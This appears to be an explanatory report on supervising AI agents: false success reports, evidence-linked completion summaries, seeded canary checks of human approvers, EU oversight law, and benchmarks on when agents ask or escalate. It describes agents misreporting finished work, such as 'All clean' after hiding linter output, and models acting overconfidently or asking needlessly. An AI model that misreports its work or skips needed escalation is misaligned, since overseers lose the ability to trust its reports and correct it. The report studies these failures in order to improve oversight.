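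The agents had usually done real work. One combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version of the software. A third ran a tool that checks code for errors, kept only the line showing that the tool had run, and reported "All clean". Later checks found a formatting error.

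The problems like these that users noticed took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time to sort out. The 37% includes claims that lacked support but may have been true, and it may not apply to company projects because the sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish them.

Misreporting is a growing share of the problems that developers complain about. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, some from the collection that Yang and colleagues used. Of the episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, 23% involved an inaccurate report. That share rose over time while objections became less common overall, so misreporting may only have declined more slowly than other faults.

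To judge a report of success, a supervisor needs to know how often such reports are false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false claims of success in simulated customer service. Among failed tasks, agents claimed success in 45% of airline tasks and 47% of retail tasks. Most tasks succeeded, however. If every successful airline task also ended with a claim of success, about one in nine success claims on airline tasks was false.

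In a third set of tasks, on phone and internet service, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, so an agent that declared the problem solved too early could learn of its mistake at once. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an outside check on the result helps a great deal.

When an agent admits a failure, it is probably right. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, compared final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervisor with little time should check claims of success first.

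Newer models may do this less. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. Fewer false claims would do less damage, but each remaining one would be harder to spot, because the lead would have even more reason to believe the report.

### Evidence the agent did not write

If the agent wrongly believes that website orders cover all purchases, its summary, its explanation and any checklist it fills in will all contain that mistake. These can look like three pieces of evidence even though they come from the same source. A report should link its claims to records that do not depend on what the agent believes, such as a database's count of deleted rows, the output of a test, the version history of a program or the log of a backup system.

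As with the numbers in an approval request, the harness should supply these records directly, because an agent that copies them can leave out an important line, as happened with "All clean". The records also have to match the claim. Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of success identify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. A version number beside the health check would have shown that "deployed and healthy" referred to the old software. Results from tests the agent wrote are real, but they are weaker evidence because the agent chose what to test.

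Good records can also replace a lot of reading. Suppose the agent had ignored the lead's decision and deleted all 12,000 customers, including the 300 with support contracts. If the lead opened five deleted records at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 300 would be

1 − (1 − 300 ÷ 12,000)⁵ ≈ 12%

The lead would have to open about 119 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one deleted customer with a support contract. A single database query that counts these customers would find all 300. Reading a few examples is likely to miss an error that affects only a few records, though it works well for errors that affect most of them.

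Somebody has to think of the right query, though, and the lead may not have time. A second model can do some of this checking before the report arrives. Yang and colleagues built one that breaks a report into separate claims and compares each with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60% when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which claims were unfaithful, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the checker helps people make better decisions.

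A checker that forms an overall impression may do much worse. Advani asked several models whether an agent had completed its task, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent's confident closing words misled them. These models were older than the one Yang and colleagues used, so the method may not explain the whole difference, but comparing each claim with a record gives the checker more reliable evidence than the agent's tone.

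### A morning report that takes a minute to read

Before deleting anything, the agent checked its list again and found that twelve customers had placed an order in the meantime. This is the report that the lead finds the next morning:

> **The deletion is finished, but I made an assumption that needs checking by January 3, when the backup expires and we can no longer restore anything.** I counted only orders placed on the website. Phone orders are in a system I can't open, so I may have deleted customers who order only by phone. I also haven't checked whether the law requires us to keep any of these records. Could you ask sales about phone-only customers and legal about the records by then? I'll restore any customers you want back. I tested 100 records from the backup and all came back correctly, but I haven't checked whether the whole backup restores. I deleted 11,688 customers with no purchases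 for two years. I kept the 300 with support contracts, as you decided, and 12 who had ordered since I made the list. The system attached records showing 11,688 customers deleted (database log), no deleted customers with a support contract (query after the deletion), and 100 of 100 test records restored (backup log).

The report is under 200 words long, so most people can read it in less than a minute. The headline serves the same purpose as the severity step in I-PASS, because the lead can see from it that the job is not an emergency but is not quite finished. The doubts come next, so a lead who stops reading after a few lines has still seen what needs their attention. If the report had opened with "11,688 inactive records deleted", the lead could have gone to the next meeting without reading about the phone orders. The report gives numbers with their sources instead of check marks.

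The evidence for putting doubts first is indirect. Many participants in the Microsoft studies said they valued the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors, but the researchers did not test different ways of ordering the report. The main weakness of a list of doubts is that it includes only those the agent is aware of. An agent that had never come across the phone orders could not have mentioned them, so the report should also describe what the agent looked at. "I counted only orders placed on the website" would alert a lead who knows that the company takes orders by phone, even if the agent did not.

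An agent could also list too many doubts. Thirty untested possibilities would hide the one that matters, and if every report began with "please check", the lead would soon ignore it. The agent should include only doubts that could change what the lead does, and leave the rest in the log. When a job needs nothing from the lead, the agent should say so in the headline.

A reply such as "I'll ask sales and legal this week, and the rest can stand" would show that the lead understands what is still open. If the lead doesn't reply, the agent should ask again well before January 3, because the deletion will become permanent if the lead hasn't answered by then.

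## Checking that supervisors are still deciding

A reply that mentions sales and legal suggests that the lead has read the report. Most replies are just "yes", though, so a company needs another way to find out whether its supervisors still make real decisions. Suppose the company in the customer-records job now has 30 team leads, who each get about ten requests a day from agents. The head of operations wants to know how many of the unsound requests the leads would refuse.

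### Four ways to find out

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A change that may be worth looking into | Whether the approved requests were sound |
| Time to answer | That an answer came too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether someone who took two minutes understood it |
| Later audit | Real unsound requests that a supervisor approved | Whether the supervisor thought about the sound ones |
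| Seeded checks | How often a supervisor refuses requests known to be unsound | How the supervisor would handle a different kind of problem |

The careful lead and the habitual lead in the earlier example both approved 97% of their requests, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether a supervisor is still deciding. A trend is hard to interpret too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, which could mean that they have started to give in, but could also mean that the agent has improved.

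Review time is more useful at the extremes. An average adult needs about half a minute to read the rewritten deletion request, so a lead who approves it after two seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, unless the whole text appeared in a notification first. Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. But people get faster with practice, and a slow answer may only mean that the phone was open on a desk.

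In an audit, someone with time and access to the full records reviews past approvals and judges whether each request was sound. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes such audits among the known remedies for rubber-stamping, along with asking people to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. But unsound requests are rare. Even the habitual lead's 970 approvals included only 19, so an auditor who checked 100 of those approvals at random would find about two unsound requests on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

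It makes more sense to audit the highest-stakes approvals, such as deletions and payments. The auditor should also check refusals, since otherwise nobody learns how many were mistaken. Hindsight is a problem, because an auditor who knows that customers complained will think the request was more obviously wrong than it could have seemed to the lead at 9:55.

A seeded check is an unsound but harmless request or result that the company inserts to see whether the supervisor notices. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries. For example, the harness might ask a lead to approve the deletion of 400 old accounts and mention that 25 of them have unpaid invoices. If the lead approves, the harness deletes nothing and explains what was wrong. Anthropic also used seeded checks when it swapped dangerous commands into its testers' prompts.

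Seeded checks can also show why the refusal rate is falling. If the agent has improved, the leads will refuse fewer of its requests but just as many of the seeded ones. If the leads have stopped reading, they will refuse fewer of both.

### Reading the results

The important measure compares how often a supervisor refuses unsound requests with how often they refuse sound ones. Suppose two leads each refuse 16 of 20 seeded checks. One also refuses 3 of 100 requests that an auditor has confirmed were sound, and the other refuses 60 of 100. Their catch rates are identical, but their sensitivity (d′) is about 2.7 and 0.6 respectively, because the second lead refuses most requests whether or not they are sound.

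Sixteen out of 20 is 80%, but with so few checks the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. The lead might be missing two unsound requests in five, or only one in twelve. At one check a week, 20 checks take nearly five months, and the lead's habits may change in that time. Reliably detecting a fall in one person's catch rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 checks before the change and 80 after it, or about three years of weekly checks.

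A few checks are enough to spot someone who has stopped reading altogether, though. A lead who catches 80% of unsound requests would miss three checks in a row less than 1% of the time, while a lead who catches 5% would do so 86% of the time. But even among 30 leads who all catch 80%, the chance that at least one misses their first three checks is about one in five, so a manager should respond to three misses with a conversation rather than a penalty.

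The company can learn more by pooling the results. If each of the 30 leads gets two checks in a month and they catch 48 of the 60, the interval narrows to between 68% and 88%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because answers from the same lead tend to be similar, as do answers to the same check. The pooled result is still precise enough to compare two designs of approval request, which may be more useful than ranking the leads.

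All these figures depend on how hard the checks are. A company could get almost any catch rate by making the checks more blatant or more subtle, so it should keep the mix constant and report different kinds separately. A miss also doesn't prove that nobody looked. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where the agent's code ignored refunds, somebody could have run a sensible test with cancelled charges without exposing the defect. If most of the leads miss the same check, the cause is more likely to be the wording of the request than the leads.

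### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airports have the closest thing to a working system of seeded checks. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how it works. Real guns and bombs are so rare that a security officer might never see one, so the software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the officer reports it, the system immediately shows that the threat was fake. The airport records what share of the fakes each officer finds. Under EU rules, officers at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

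Officers at the European airport in the study found 88% of the fakes, and earlier studies elsewhere reported about 80% to 90%. But some of the fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Officers rated 65% of the fakes among loose items in a tray as unrealistic in some way, compared with 8% of the fakes in bags.

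An officer who learns to spot these flaws can score well without getting any better at finding real weapons. The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose, since officers considered two thirds of the images realistic. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports a much worse result from the United States, where screeners failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal government test in 2015. The two figures come from different countries and different kinds of test, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the fakes inflate officers' scores. It is still a good reason not to treat a score on seeded checks as the catch rate for real dangers.

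Supervisors could recognize a seeded approval request if it mentions a customer nobody has heard of or arrives when no agent is running. The company can avoid some of this by basing seeded requests on real unsound ones found in its audits, with the names and numbers changed.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Airports have a second reason to add fake threats, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a laboratory experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also answer "nothing there" sooner when targets are rare, and they raise fewer false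 alarms. Some of the change therefore happens because people are less ready to report a target, not because they are less able to see one.

Researchers disagree about some of the reasons people miss rare targets. Fleck (2007) found that many misses were hasty button presses, which people fixed when they could change their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds drift when almost nothing happens in a task. An "undo" button would help agents' supervisors if they answer hastily, but not if their minds wander. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that a chance to correct or confirm an answer did not help in harder searches, and judging an approval request is probably more like those.

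In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which Chen and Howe describe, volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half had a target, and told people after each image in the bursts whether they had been right. The miss rate for the rare targets fell to the same level as in the bursts. But false alarms rose as well, so people hardly got better at telling images with a target from those without one.

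Two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, also found that bursts improved sensitivity. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were still better at spotting threats in the next set of bags, where threats were rare again. Chen and Howe estimate that the benefit lasts only a few dozen images.

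Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets out, which is closer to how a company would use seeded checks. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten had a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

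The students improved only at finding targets that appeared in the additional displays. If all of these contained a T, the students got no better at finding an O. Seeded deletions might therefore keep a lead alert to bad deletions without helping them catch a request to email customer data to the wrong company. This is a particular worry for unusual dangers. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security, found that players were very poor at detecting the kinds of item that hardly ever came up.

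Showing targets more often therefore restores some of the lost detection. Feedback seems to matter less. Becker and colleagues concluded from their last experiment that the benefit came from people expecting more frequent targets, not from the feedback alone.

A company would need many fake requests to get this benefit. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one display in six was added, raising the share with a target from 10% to 25%. At that rate, a lead with ten real requests a day would also have to answer two fake ones. One check a week is enough to measure a group of leads, but it is probably far too rare to keep any of them alert.

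It is also unclear whether any of this applies to approval requests, which take longer than a glance and depend on understanding as much as on looking. In Yan's experiment, making unsound requests more common did not help people catch more of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks, and says researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in real work. Seeded checks in ordinary jobs would help fill that gap.

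### The case against seeding, and how to do it decently

The objection that checks add work is the easiest to answer. One check a week adds 2% to a weekly load of 50 requests, and a lead can answer it in a minute or two. Two checks a day would add 20%, which is hard to justify when the filters were meant to send the lead fewer requests.

Deception is a more serious problem, because a lead who discovers by accident that some of the requests were fake may reasonably feel tricked. But the company can announce the checks without making them useless. Chen and Howe told their participants about the fake targets, because a real clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The fakes raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with the usual system, in which two people read every image, participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was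 only weak evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. Only 13 people searched the images with fakes in each of the two experiments, so the comparison is rough. Still, knowing about the fakes did not make people stop looking.

Announced checks can damage trust in a different way. A lead who sees a strange request may think it is probably another test and approve it, expecting nothing to happen. Other leads may refuse everything unusual to protect their score. If the unsound request appears to come from the agent, the lead may trust the agent less than it deserves.

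Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance. A manager could reuse the results in performance reviews, and people whose scores affect their pay have a reason to learn to spot the tests. It would be safer to use the results to decide who needs a break or more training and which requests need rewriting, but not to decide pay or promotion.

The company should get the leads' consent before the checks begin. It should tell them roughly how often to expect a check, what it will record and who will see the results, and it should let them object. Employees can find it hard to say no to an employer, so it would help to agree the rules with staff representatives and show managers only group results, except when someone misses several checks in a row.

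The harness has to block a seeded action, whatever the lead answers. Instructing the agent not to carry it out isn't enough. The content should also be harmless to the lead. A fake report of a security breach could make the lead rush out of a meeting, and a fake question about an important customer could lead to an awkward phone call.

Disclosure should follow as soon as the lead answers:

> This was a check. Nothing has been deleted. The right answer was no because 25 of the 400 accounts had unpaid invoices.

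If the lead hasn't answered by the end of the day, the harness should withdraw the request and explain it anyway. It should also keep the exchange out of the agent's conversation, so the agent doesn't take the lead's answer as an instruction about the real job.

Seeded errors in completion reports need more care than seeded requests. Approving a fake request has no effect, but a lead who believes a fake report may repeat it to a colleague before the correction arrives. A company that is new to seeding should probably start with requests. No one has tested any of these safeguards with people who supervise agents, and most are design judgments.

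### Workload, practice and the authority to refuse

Supervisors may also lose the knowledge they need to judge a request. Mitchell and colleagues argue that as people hand more work to an agent, they practise it less and become less able to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. A lead who has not written a database query for two years may no longer think to ask where the company stores its support contracts.

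*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts. It also cites an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but that is weak evidence about whether someone would catch a bad deletion. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. The basic argument is plausible, but nobody knows how fast supervisors of agents lose their skills or how much that lowers their catch rate.

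The obvious remedy is regular practice without the agent. A lead might do one small clean-up by hand every month, from defining "inactive" to checking the result. This takes time the agent was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for work where a mistake would be serious and only a person could notice it. New staff need this practice more urgently, because they may never learn the job properly if an agent has always done it for them.

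Workload is easier to control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one danger of using many agents together. A company can limit how many requests each lead gets per day. To choose the limit, it can compare how many seeded checks the leads catch on quiet and busy days, though it would need to pool results from many leads over several months to see a difference.

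Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Whoever takes over the customer-records job halfway through won't know why the first lead kept the 300 customers, so it is better to rotate part-time supervisors between jobs than during one. Adding a second approver may help less than you'd expect. According to Chen and Howe, Wolfe and colleagues found that when one person misses a rare target, a second person tends to miss it too.

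None of this helps much if refusing would hurt the team lead. Mitchell and colleagues advise against having people approve work they benefit from, and against productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A team lead nearly always benefits when the job gets finished, so the company might ask somebody outside the team to approve permanent deletions. It can also look at what happened after past refusals. If managers overruled most of them, or blamed the leads for the delays, the leads have probably learned to approve.

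### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws to mention automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company providing a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that lets supervisors "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. Supervisors must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

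These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. An agent that tidies customer records would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

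Awareness is also a weak requirement. A provider could warn about automation bias in the manual, and supervisors could read the warning and still approve everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many bad outputs supervisors catch.

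Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, made a broader criticism of laws like this in a 2022 paper. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies can make matters worse by making flawed systems seem safe. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review the case. Under a similar rule, the company with 30 team leads would test whether the leads catch unsound deletions before letting agents propose deletions on the live database. If the leads caught only a few, the company would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on them, such as archiving old records instead of deleting them.

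## Testing whether agents ask well

The company with 30 team leads also has to choose an agent, but it can learn little about handoffs from the scores developers usually publish. In most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, the agent gets complete instructions and is graded only on the finished work. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers largely measure success by task outcomes such as speed and accuracy.

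Suppose two agents are told to clear out the inactive customers. One guesses that "inactive" means no purchases for two years, and the other asks. If the guess is right, both delete the same records and get the same score, although the first agent may guess wrong on the next job. If the instructions had defined "inactive", neither agent would have needed to ask.

To test whether an agent asks well, a benchmark has to withhold information the agent needs and can't work out, and provide a person, or a model playing one, who knows it. It also has to penalise needless questions, because otherwise an agent that asked about everything would get full marks.

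### Gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench, a benchmark from Scale AI, meets all these conditions. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) started with 300 tasks that models could mostly solve, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Human annotators then put three to five gaps in each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one task, the model must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told how quick a stop has to be.

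The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. They also kept a task only if models that could not ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time.

An agent can discover most of the gaps only after it has started work. It may not realise that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven similar columns. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with and without access to the databases. It resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of the gaps. The agent in the customer-records job, for example, could not have asked about support contracts it had not yet found.

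The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. Another language model, which has a list of the gaps and their answers, responds. If a question targets one of the gaps, the model returns the answer. It replies "irrelevant question" to any other question, including one that is too broad.

### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two proportions:

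precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This average, the harmonic mean, stays low if either proportion is low. Suppose the customer-records job has four gaps, and three agents attempt it.

| Agent | Questions asked | Relevant questions | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
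|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once | 1 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Asks selectively | 5 | 3 | 3 of 4 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks about everything | 50 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 8% | 100% | 15% |

The selective agent scores 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. The agent that asks 50 questions resolves every gap but gets the lowest score.

Ask-F1 weights all gaps equally. That is reasonable in HiL-Bench, where any unresolved gap makes the solution wrong, but in the customer-records job it would penalise an agent as much for not asking about the report's layout as for not asking about 300 paying customers. HiL-Bench also fills at most one gap per question, which discourages the agent from combining two questions, though a lead with five minutes to spare might prefer them combined.

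Because every HiL-Bench task has gaps, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent asks questions when its instructions are complete. *CONTRA* (2026) covers this case for programming tasks by including questions about fully specified tasks in the total asked, which lowers the agent's precision.

### How well models did

The table shows the results for four models. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts was correct.

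| Task and model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 55% | 14% | 22% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
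| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% |

The models passed almost none of the tasks when they couldn't ask questions. Letting them ask helped much less than it could have, especially in programming, where the models know many common solutions and tended to pick a plausible one instead of asking.

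The pass rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four about 14% of the time, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks. An agent can therefore ask fairly well and still fail most tasks, which is why Ask-F1 is useful alongside the pass rate.

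The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although the tasks had four gaps on average. Gemini asked between six and seven, many of them too broad. In 8 of 20 database failures where Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it instead of asking.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. Both scores are about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3. The ranking can't be compared directly with the table above, because Scale Labs does not label the ranked score and Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 24% of all tasks in the original paper. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar tasks, since 200 of the benchmark's 300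 tasks are public.

### Overconfident and underconfident models

In HiL-Bench, the agent has almost no chance of guessing correctly, but at work it often has a fairly good guess and must decide whether it is good enough to act on. *Act or Escalate?* tested eight models on this decision, using records of what people had done. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

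In some versions, the prompt set the cost of a wrong answer at four times the cost of escalating to a human. To minimize expected cost, the model should then escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

To find out how cautious the models were by default, the researchers left out the costs but gave each model a hint about its likely accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was lowest for GPT-5-mini, at 53%, so it usually acted even when its answer was little better than a coin flip. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would usually escalate even an answer that was certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold, which was 56% for the smaller of two Qwen models and 81% for the larger.

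Escalating too rarely and escalating too often both raise the cost. When a model is 65% accurate, acting costs an average of 1.4 units (35% × 4) and escalating costs 1. The small Qwen model would usually act, which costs 40% more than escalating. At 85% accuracy, acting costs an average of only 0.6 units, but GPT-5-nano would usually escalate because its threshold is 91%.

The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its confidence in its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Mixtral 8x7B's escalation rate implied an expected accuracy of 97%, while the models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most cases.

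GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but the average hid large errors. Its confidence was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Confidence was also largely unrelated to how readily models escalated. Mixtral 8x7B was very overconfident but escalated often, so a company can't use an agent's confidence in its answers to predict how readily it will ask for help.

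Stating the four-to-one cost ratio in the prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating from 65% to 76%, but the small Qwen model improved only from 62% to 64%. When the models also reasoned longer before choosing, they reached 87% and 79%. A lead could try the same thing by telling the agent roughly how long a mistake would take to fix.

These were simple yes-or-no predictions by older models, so the exact thresholds don't apply to current agents. The large differences between models are a good reason to test each new one before relying on it.

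### Saying it would ask and then not asking

*Act or Escalate?* gives the model an explicit choice between acting and escalating. In real work, the agent has to think of asking by itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models both ways. The models first read descriptions of proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to go ahead, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They then got 48 of the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools, and could ask the user a question at any point.

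All ten models asked less often when they did the work than when they judged what they would do. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. When the models did the work, for instance, nobody showed them the risky action or mentioned permission. Still, a company that only asks an agent what it would do will probably overestimate how often the agent stops to check.

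Pochampally also built pairs of situations that differ in one important feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. To show that a high score can be misleading, Pochampally wrote a crude rule, after seeing the test, that looked for risky words. The rule agreed with human annotators on 69% of the situations, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Most models changed their answers in about half to two thirds of the pairs. Pairs like these test whether an agent's answer changes when the facts do, which is also the standard for whether a supervisor is making a real decision.

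The annotators were three computer science students, who often disagreed about when an agent should ask. Clear instructions remove much of this uncertainty. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it at least 97% of the time. So the lead can expect better results from "ask me before you delete any customer with an active contract" than from "use your judgement".

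### What a question takes from the user

Ask-F1 treats all relevant questions alike, but one may take five seconds to answer and another five minutes. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge more for questions that are hard to read or that the agent didn't need to ask:

attention cost = sum over all questions of [1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)]

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. Each question therefore uses between one and three units. A language model gives both scores. A question has high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it.

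Suppose the agent in the customer-records job sends the lead these two questions, with scores made up for illustration:

| Question | r | v | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "300 of these customers still pay for support. Should I keep their records?" | 18 | 10 | 1 + 0.1 + 0 | 1.1 |
| "Does the retention predicate join on contract status, and if so how many rows match?" | 6 | 1 | 1 + 0.7 + 0.9 | 2.6 |

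The total is 3.7 units. The second question accounts for most of it because it is full of jargon and the agent could have found the answer in the database.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline, a phone company and a shopping site. A simulated customer began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The researchers then set an interruption budget, a hard limit on how many optional questions the agent could ask per task.

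| Limit | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Task reward is the benchmark's score for the result. The third column makes tight limits on questions look better than they are, because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. The last column counts only the extra reward that came from asking, and agents limited to one question lost about half of it.

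A firm limit worked much better than an instruction to ask sparingly, which cut the cost by only 16%. The limit applied to messages, so an agent could put several questions in one, but a limit of one message still cut the number of questions by 68%.

Models also differed greatly in how much they gained by asking. On the phone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points of reward over not asking. GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points. The same limit on questions would therefore lower one agent's performance much more than another's.

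To check the formula against human judgement, two annotators compared pairs of conversations without knowing their attention costs. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. The value score alone agreed with the annotators 74% of the time, while the number of words in the questions agreed 57% of the time, little better than chance. People seem to mind a pointless question more than a long one. However, the annotators were reading finished conversations, not being interrupted while they worked.

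The formula also leaves out questions the agent should have asked. On the shopping site, agents without a limit learned only 31% of what the customers wanted, so asking too little was a bigger problem there than asking too much. The formula also doesn't count exchanges required by company rules, such as confirming a customer's identity. When Zhang and colleagues added one unit for each of those, the savings fell to 38%, 26% and 17%. Permission prompts are compulsory too, so a limit on optional questions would do little for a lead who gets dozens of prompts a day.

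### What these tests leave out

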